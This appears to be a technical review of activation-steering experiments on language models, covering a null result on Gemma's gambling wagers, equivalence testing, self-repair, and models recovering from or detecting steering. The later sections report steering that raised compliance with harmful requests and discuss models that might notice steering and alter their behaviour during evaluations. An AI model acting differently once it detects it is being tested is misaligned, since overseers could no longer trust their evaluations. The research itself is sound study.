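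A gambler who is 100 francs down but still at the table has a paper loss. The loss is realised once the gambler settles up and leaves. People tend to take more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones, a pattern economists call the realisation effect. The usual explanation is that people keep a mental account of each venture. While the account is open, they weigh the next bet together with the loss, so a bet that could win everything back is especially attractive. Settling the loss closes the account, and people no longer see the next bet as a way to undo the loss.

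Walsh and Barkett first described gains and losses of both kinds to 25 language models. They asked each model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of slot-machine risk from 1 to 5. The answers depended on the description, but in a different way from people's. For example, the models bet more after larger realised losses than after small ones, whereas the human findings predict that they would bet less.

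### Steering Gemma's wagers

For the steering experiment, Walsh and Barkett used Gemma 3 4B and 756 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented an outcome as still open and the other presented it as closed, in settings such as investments, expense claims and academic results. They used the mean difference between the two sets of activations at layer 18 as the direction. In 324 new pairs about casinos and investments, the closed prompt scored higher along this direction 80.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

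These 324 pairs supplied the 648 test prompts, each asking for a wager and a risk rating. The researchers scaled the direction to a length of one and added it at the last token, with positive strengths pointing towards "realised". The table shows the average change from the unsteered answers.

| Strength | Prompts compared | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 478 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
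| +50 | 476 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | 483 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | 478 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | 473 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. If the direction controlled wagers, reversing its sign should have reversed the effect, but the average wager rose slightly either way.

The absence of a reversal is less well established for risk ratings than for wagers. The ratings rose at −50 and fell from +75 onwards, as the human findings on losses would predict. But the difference between −50 and +150 is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, and without confidence intervals we can't tell whether it is more than noise.

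The zero medians add little evidence, because the median change would be zero even if steering raised a third of the wagers by 100 francs and left the rest alone. The mean change would then be 33 francs. The means in the table are too small for that, but they would be consistent with a rise of 100 francs on about one prompt in eight.

Walsh and Barkett also looked for a link between the representation and behaviour without steering. The model wagered 84 francs more for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's reading along the direction. After the researchers accounted for differences between prompts, such as the setting and the amount at stake, this fell to a non-significant 5 francs. Within matched pairs, the gap in readings correlated at 0.072 with the gap in wagers and at 0.001 with the gap in risk ratings. If all 324 pairs contributed, the wager correlation is compatible with a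 true correlation between about −0.04 and 0.18, so a strong link is unlikely. But if the model treated each outcome as either open or closed, that distinction could affect wagers even though the size of the gap in readings would not.

### How much the null result can show

As a positive control, the researchers asked the model to label each scenario "realised" or "paper" and compared the probabilities of the two labels. Steering at +100 raised the share of "realised" labels from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent (37 more out of 648), and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0 per cent (13 fewer). They did not test random directions, so it is unclear whether other vectors of the same length would have had as large an effect. They also used a slightly different vector, made from all the pairs, including the test prompts. Some prompts contained the instructions twice.

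Even without steering, the model could hardly do this task. Its accuracy was 52 per cent, which implies that it labelled about 16 per cent of the realised scenarios and 12 per cent of the paper ones as "realised". The distinction was readable in its activations but had little influence on its labels.

The weak control is the study's main limitation, because it doesn't show whether any vector could have changed the wagers. A better control would use the wagers themselves. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives risk vectors from Gemma-2-9B's own judgements of gambles. If a similar vector changed Gemma 3 4B's wagers, the failure of the realisation vector would be much more informative.

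We also need to know how much Gemma's wagers change when the prompt itself changes from a paper outcome to a realised one. The main behavioural results pool 25 models, so they don't give this figure. If the change is close to zero, even a vector that reproduced the distinction perfectly should not change the wagers.

Malformed answers are a smaller problem. At −50, 222 of the 648 answers did not consist of exactly two whole numbers, and the failure rate ranged from 21 to 49 per cent depending on which model had written the prompts. About a quarter of the prompts dropped out of each comparison in the table. These exclusions could conceal an effect if steering tended to change the wager in the same answers that it made malformed. But even if all 175 wagers missing at +150 had risen by 100 francs, the average rise over all the prompts would have been only 36 francs.

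Steering at only one layer and position limits the result more seriously. Layer 18 was a sensible choice, because *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B responded most to steering at that layer, on average over 38 multiple-choice datasets. But steering at the last token leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, including those that indicate whether the loss is settled. Later layers can still get the original information from those tokens through attention.

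The lack of a reversal at −50 doesn't show that the steering was strong enough, because noise could hide a small reversal. Walsh and Barkett argue that it does, since a dose that was merely too weak should still have produced some reversal. Comparing the doses with the natural difference between prompts is more useful. On the test prompts, paper and realised readings were 137 apart on average. If the researchers measured readings in the same units as steering strength, +150 slightly exceeded this gap, while −50 covered only about a third of it. The positive doses were therefore probably adequate, but the test of reversal was weak.

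### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, because a small or noisy study can miss a real one. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides beforehand the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large. The usual method applies a one-sided test at each of these two limits, at the 5 per cent level. The result passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between them.

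Suppose a change of 20 francs would matter, and steering raises wagers by an average of 8 francs, with a standard deviation of 200 francs between prompts. The standard error is 200 divided by the square root of the number of prompts, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of 8.

| Prompts | Standard error | 90% interval (francs) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | −8.4 to 24.4 | Inconclusive |
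| 1,600 | 5 | −0.2 to 16.2 | Too small to matter |
| 6,400 | 2.5 | 3.9 to 12.1 | Real, but too small to matter |

With 400 prompts, an ordinary test finds no significant effect, but the data are compatible with one large enough to matter. Walsh and Barkett report no standard deviations, so readers can't run an equivalence test on their results. At +150, with a limit of 20 francs, the wagers would pass that test only if the standard deviation of the changes were below about 95 francs.

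*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports an equivalence test. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning, which the paper calls overthinking. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, against 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried to correct errors by steering along directions computed from such differences.

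On 1,273 questions, the main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.4 to 2.0. This interval falls within the limits of ±2.5 that Liu had set beforehand. The null result is much better supported than the one for Gemma's wagers, though it applies only to that method at that dose. Liu also argues that 29 configurations would almost never all come out near zero if the true effect were 2.5 points. That calculation is valid only if the configurations are independent, but they share a model, a set of questions and closely related vectors. Some configurations also provide weaker evidence of no effect when considered individually. For example, steering five layers at once lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and at similar precision the interval would extend to about −3.8, outside Liu's limits.

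### Working through the explanations

If the effect is small, researchers still have to explain why. The table lists possible explanations in a sensible order for testing, using the wagers as the example. The earlier ones are faults in the experiment, which researchers need to rule out before they can conclude anything about the model.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
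| Wrong direction, layer or position | Copy whole activations from realised prompts into paper prompts, at various layers and tokens | Copying changes wagers where the vector did not |
| Dose too weak or too strong | Measure the whole dose-response curve, in units of the natural gap | Wagers change at another strength while answers stay coherent |
| Insensitive measure | Steer with a vector for risk-taking, and record the probability of each wager | The risk vector has no effect either, or only the probabilities change |
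| Opposite effects that cancel | Compare changes prompt by prompt, over several runs | The same prompts rise, and the same ones fall, each time |
| Redundancy | Edit several layers, tokens and directions together | The joint edit works where single edits fail |
| Representation not used | Remove the direction everywhere | Wagers still differ as much between paper and realised prompts, after the other tests have found nothing |

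The last test makes sense only if Gemma's wagers differ between the two kinds of prompt. If an equivalence test shows that they don't, the model isn't using the distinction for this task, no matter how it represents it.

As with personality traits, the direction that separates activations best may steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, such as to answer both in JSON (a data format) and in plain text. The mean-difference direction separated the cases most clearly, but steering along it scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition. A direction averaged from several probes scored 0.530 on the same measure.

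A concept can also be present at a layer where steering has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied facts and simple patterns, such as capital cities and the days of the week, in Gemma-2-2B. A small trained network could recover the right answer from layer 15 more than 70 per cent of the time. When Billa applied the model's output matrix to that layer, the right answer never came first. Steering had no effect in the middle layers but worked in later ones, where the output matrix could also recover the answer. No single layer is reliably best for steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that the best layer for changing a model's output language varied with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the change.

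That study also illustrates redundancy, since removing its language direction left some information about which language to use. Silencing LIP in monkeys had little effect on how well they judged motion, possibly because other areas made up for the loss. A model may also counteract the steering as it writes, which would also leave no effect on its final answer.

In Liu's experiments, adding the overthinking direction produced no reliable gain, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the lack of gain that the model does not use the direction. The direction overlapped heavily with one that separated wrong answers from right ones in general, so it may carry information that the model needs to answer correctly, or lie close to a direction that does.

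Liu also ran a positive control, using the same code to steer the model on 50 borderline requests. The model refused 7 of them more often when steered one way than the other, and refused none less often. This shows that the code worked, but not that steering could improve exam answers. A small network trained to adjust the activations did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, so the measure could detect an improvement.

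### Answers that move the wrong way

An average change of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. For example, steering might raise Gemma's wagers after gains and lower them after losses, so researchers should report the two cases separately.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For about a third of all questions, steering made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. A vector with no consistent effect should move about half of the answers the wrong way, so there is no sign that steering worked on the worst datasets. The overall rate of one third is more ambiguous, because it could come from a weak effect with a lot of noise or from a strong effect that reverses on certain questions.

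Braun tried to improve the vectors by building them from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better. Vectors for the same behaviour could be almost perpendicular, with cosines as low as 0.07, yet they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. This suggests how the model represents a behaviour matters more for steering than the wording of the prompts. However, there was much less overlap in the individual questions on which the vectors moved answers the right way.

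In the conditions that Liu re-ran, steering changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers to the medical questions. With two kinds of steering, at least twice as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the model came to favour one answer letter. Liu sampled the answers with a little randomness, so some would have changed without steering. The probe's confidence did not predict which questions steering would correct (correlation −0.002).

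### Predicting where steering will fail

Braun found two warning signs in the activations used to build a vector. One is inconsistent contrasts, where the differences between paired activations point in many directions, so that their average represents few of them well. The other is overlap between the positive and negative activations when both are measured along the vector. A standard measure of overlap is the discriminability index,

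d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with more consistent contrasts and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

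Bhattarai and Alhanai found much the same in six models. They measured steerability as the slope of a line plotting the logit difference between the target answer and the alternative against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Part of this correlation may reflect differences in dose, because they did not scale the vectors to equal length.

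They also built artificial activations from known directions plus noise and compared each mean-difference vector with the true direction. The match was closer when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). If real models behave similarly, then when groups overlap, the researcher has often failed to find the right direction. A null result from such a vector is weak evidence about whether the model uses the construct.

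Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion in their study of 50 behaviours, where the separation between positive and negative examples explained almost none of the variation in steering success (R² = 0.002). But their measures differ in several ways from those in the other two studies.

They did not divide the separation by the scatter. A vector whose groups are 10 apart with a standard deviation of 10 would therefore rank above one whose groups are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5, although the second pair overlaps far less. When Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on personality and attitude questions, steerability had a correlation of −0.03 with the squared length of the mean difference and 0.70 with the signal-to-noise ratio. However, the rank correlation for squared length was 0.49, and squared length alone predicted steerability fairly well in the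 Qwen and Gemma models. Ignoring the scatter may therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

Bas and Novak also describe separation in two ways, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the example texts, so it is unclear which they measured. They measured success by the average trait score of the steered answers, not by the change that steering produced, so a behaviour that the model already shows would score well even if its vector did nothing. Their result is a reason not to judge a vector by its length, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on overlap.

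Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose which layers to steer. They steered five behaviours in three models, and compared a search of the three layers with the highest d′ to a full search of 22 layers. On multiple-choice questions, the best of the three achieved a median of 97 per cent of the improvement available from the full search. In free text, the figure was between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on which tokens supplied the vector. Using only the layer with the highest d′ was riskier, and achieved a median of 33 per cent for vectors made from the last token of a response.

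The geometry was less useful for classifying single answers. The researchers fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this test was almost perfect at identifying whether an answer showed the target behaviour for the three behaviours with a d′ of about 5 to 10. It was close to chance for sycophancy and survival instinct, which had a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5. In free text, the results were inconsistent for all five behaviours.

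Walsh and Barkett don't give a d′ for their realisation direction, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The realised prompt had the higher reading in 89.2 per cent of the training pairs. If the differences within pairs are normally distributed, and the two readings in a pair are independent or positively correlated, d′ was at most about 1.75. That is near the bottom of the range in which Hundia and colleagues could not read single answers. Steering can still work at that level. Hundia and colleagues' survival-instinct vector raised the share of matching answers in a Llama model from 46 to 78 per cent. But the readings for the two kinds of prompt overlap heavily, so the null result in Gemma could plausibly be due to a noisy vector. It is also possible that Gemma does not use the distinction when it bets.

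## Models that recover while they are being steered

A steering vector can affect the beginning of an answer much more than the end. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report an example in Llama 3.3 70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. While steering the model with a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions, they asked it to explain how to calculate probability. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, although the vector was still active.

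### How often Llama recovered

McKenzie and colleagues asked a model 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet, and steered it with unrelated features at every token it generated. A judge model divided each answer into attempts, marking a new one only where the steered model explicitly said it was starting again or had made a mistake. The judge scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. The two attempts at explaining probability scored 0 and 75, but an improvement from 10 to 15 would also have counted.

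A model can recover only if the vector is strong enough to disrupt its answer but weak enough to let it write a coherent correction. The researchers therefore set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points, compared with about 91 without steering. When they instead used the same strength for every feature and varied it, the frequency of restarts peaked slightly below the typical threshold.

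Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers, and about half of the restarts improved the answer, so its recovery rate was 3.8 per cent. A smaller Llama model and three Gemma models had recovery rates below 1 per cent, mainly because they hardly ever restarted. No model restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers, so steering caused the restarts. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar recovery rate, 3.6 per cent, when the steering vectors came from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features.

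It is unclear why the larger model recovered more often, because it differs from the others in architecture and training as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also steered it at an earlier layer, 41 per cent of the way through, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the other models. They chose that layer partly because recoveries were clearer there, and it left more layers to process the disturbance. The smaller models may also have returned to the question without saying so, which the judge would not count. A broader judge meant to catch these silent recoveries was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to answers that this judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

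### What triggers a restart

The model might restart in response to unusual activations or to the off-topic text it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues copied the openings of off-topic steered answers into the unsteered model and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. The researchers had selected questions that produced long off-topic answers, which makes the steered rate somewhat too low for a fair comparison. Even so, off-topic text is clearly enough to trigger a restart without any mechanism that monitors activations.

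McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself. With no opening supplied, steered answers scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an on-topic opening, the steered model's continuation scored 30.4. Text the model had written after its own corrections scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. But the last score comes only from successful recoveries, while the other two come from new continuations that could go well or badly, so some of the unexplained half may be a selection effect. A fairer test would restart the steered model many times from just after each correction and score every continuation.

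### Removing 26 features

To look for a mechanism, the researchers paired each question with either its own answer or the answer to a different question, and searched for features whose activity differed between the two kinds of pairs. They found 26 and set them to zero while steering the model. As a control, they zeroed three sets of 26 random features, chosen to be active about as often and as strongly as the original 26.

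| Features removed | Restarted | Recovered | Average first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% | 26.3 |
| The 26 selected | 5.5% | 2.8% | 27.4 |
| Random | 7.9% | 4.2% | 27.1 |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by about 25 per cent, from roughly 360 to 270 answers, a drop too large to be due to chance. First attempts were hardly better, so the model had about as much to correct as before. This is good evidence that the features contribute to restarting, although they were compared with only three random sets. The features don't seem to affect how well the model corrects itself, since about half of the restarts still improved the answer.

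The evidence for a dedicated error-detecting mechanism is much weaker. Only about half of the 26 features were more active on off-topic answers. Their labels include hesitation, dismay at a mistake and document formatting, so some may just help the model write phrases such as "wait". The features were on average 4.4 times as active before a correction as in answers that were on topic from the start. To show that this activity leads to corrections, the researchers would also need to compare it with activity in off-topic answers that the model never corrected.

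A test on 20 new questions, with about 240 answers per condition, gave a similar but less certain result. Removing all 26 features reduced restarts from 23 to 14. Removing only the 18 that tended to be more active on off-topic answers reduced them to 13, and removing only the other 8 reduced them to 11. If the two groups were separate parts of one detector, we would expect removing both to reduce restarts the most. It did not, but the counts are too small to rule out that possibility.

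Removing the 26 features left about 75 per cent of restarts in the main experiment. These may depend on features that the search missed, or they may need no special mechanism, since human text used in training includes many examples of writers correcting themselves. Other components may also have compensated for the removed features, in which case those features normally account for more than a quarter of restarts.

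### Self-repair after a component is removed

Researchers found compensation in language models before they found recovery from steering. "Backup" attention heads were already known in GPT-2 when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on factual statements. The team replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before, and some late feedforward layers, which normally reduce the probability of the most likely word, reduced it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

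Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was usually incomplete, varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from rescaling the residual stream. Removing a head often makes the residual stream vector shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

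Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components behind self-repair are already compensating before anything is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to a logit and a later component subtracts 6 in response, for a total of 4. If researchers remove the neuron, the later component subtracts nothing, so the total falls to 0. The logit has dropped by 4 instead of 10, so 6 points appear to have been repaired, although no component detected the loss or took over the neuron's role.

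To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from one or two important neurons in each of four models that were judging statements true or false. They describe a later component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 at the normal signal, 0 when the signal distinguishing true from false is absent, and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for components that oppose it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a loss would have produced a step. The result covers mainly one task and one answer token, so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way.

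Later layers also counteract added activity. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that scaling up one layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly, roughly in proportion. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that layers tend to move disturbed activations back towards regions that activations from natural text occupy. On their account, steering works when it pushes an activation from one such region into another, for instance from compliance into refusal.

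The strength of this correction depends on the direction of the disturbance. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that models resisted small disturbances, but did so less along directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, than along mixtures of two such directions. This may help explain why random vectors often have less effect than steering vectors of equal length.

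Correction by later layers could also explain some null results. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports steering diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps, along a direction for time. Steering at early layers had little effect, and probes showed that later layers returned the reading almost to normal unless the researchers steered towards extreme values. Probing every layer after the intervention would show whether the realisation vector in Gemma faded before it could affect the wagers.

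Ablation studies need a different check. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the effect of removing each component, first with a known set of other components intact and then with that set removed. Components whose effects grow once the set is gone are likely backups. Applying this method to the 26 features in Llama could help show whether compensation explains some of the remaining restarts.

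### Detecting steering without resisting it

Some models can detect an injected concept without special training, though not reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injections. The training used vectors for 500 concepts, along with random vectors, prompts that named the wrong concept, and trials with no injection. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

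The models had not learned to detect every disturbance. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64 per cent for methods that produced vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, and below 10 per cent for methods with a cosine similarity under 0.3.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of this increase comes from the trained models staying coherent. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B model's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't contain the intended wrong answer. The trained model remained fluent and gave that answer more often.

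Whether the trained Qwen model is more susceptible to steering on harmful requests than the original depends on how we measure susceptibility. Strong steering raised compliance from 1 to 19 per cent in the original and from 23 to 55 per cent in the trained model. The trained model's increase is larger in percentage points, 32 against 18, but steering multiplied its odds of complying by about 4, compared with 23 for the original. The factor of 23 is very uncertain because the original complied with only one request out of 100 without steering. Training clearly weakened refusals even without steering, and it damaged other abilities in some models. Comparing the trained models with copies trained for equally long on an unrelated task would show whether learning to detect steering made them more susceptible.

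Detecting steering need not make a model resist it. Suppose steering raises an activation from 2 to 7 along some direction. To detect this, a model needs only a later layer that responds to unusually high values and makes "yes" more likely when someone asks about an injection. To resist, it must subtract about 5, or stop relying on that direction, before it computes its answer. The training examples taught the models to report injections, but not to answer correctly despite them. A model can also resist steering without detecting it, since its layers can move an activation back to its usual region without the model being able to report the change.

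### Measuring effects over the course of an answer

If a model recovers partway through, an average over the whole answer can be misleading. Suppose researchers steer three models towards cooking and measure the percentage of sentences about it in each quarter of their answers:

| Pattern | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recovery | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
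| Delayed effect | 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 40 |

The averages are identical, but scoring only the final sentences would show no effect in the second model and a very strong one in the third. Averaging over many answers can also hide rare recoveries. If 3.8 per cent of answers improve by 60 points and the rest don't change, the mean rises by only about 2 points. Researchers should score answers in segments and look at individual answers as well as the average curve.

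Some steering effects do not fade. *VERS* (2026) reports that the effect of steering was as strong at the end of long answers, mostly to mathematics questions, as at the beginning. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found that steering for only a few tokens, or even one, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. Such brief steering could influence the format of a final answer that came after reasoning.

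A brief intervention can have a lasting effect through the activations that the model stores for earlier tokens or through the words it has already written. The *VERS* experiments measured the first route by running the same finished text through the model with and without steering, which was applied only at paragraph breaks. Steering greatly changed the probabilities of the words immediately after the breaks but hardly changed those of later words, so stored activations carried little of the lasting effect. McKenzie and colleagues isolated the second route by giving the unsteered model openings copied from steered text, without the altered activations.

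Some newer methods adjust the steering as the model writes. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes one that steers more often when recent text has moved away from the target behaviour. This may be useful for controlling a model, but in an experiment the amount of steering would depend on the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain, because a model that resisted more would receive more steering. Researchers who use such a method need to report how much steering each answer received, or repeat the same steering schedule with a control vector.

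### When the model responds to being manipulated

A model that detects steering could change its behaviour in response, as a person might after guessing what a psychology experiment is about. This would be a particular problem when researchers steer a model to suppress its belief that it is being tested, because the steering would be evidence of a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that models might adjust their behaviour in such evaluations, but their experiments don't show a model doing so.

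Instructions about distraction can change how a model responds to steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, though still only about half of the restarts improved the answer. Telling the model that someone was steering it also helped, but so did simply telling it not to get distracted. The improvement therefore need not depend on the model understanding that it is being manipulated.

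To check whether a result occurs because the model notices the steering, researchers can also steer it with vectors for unrelated concepts that it detects about as often. If noticing an intervention causes the change in behaviour, these control vectors should have a similar effect. Asking about the intervention during the task could make the model suspicious, but researchers can save the state of the run, let the model finish its answer, and ask in a separate copy started from that state.
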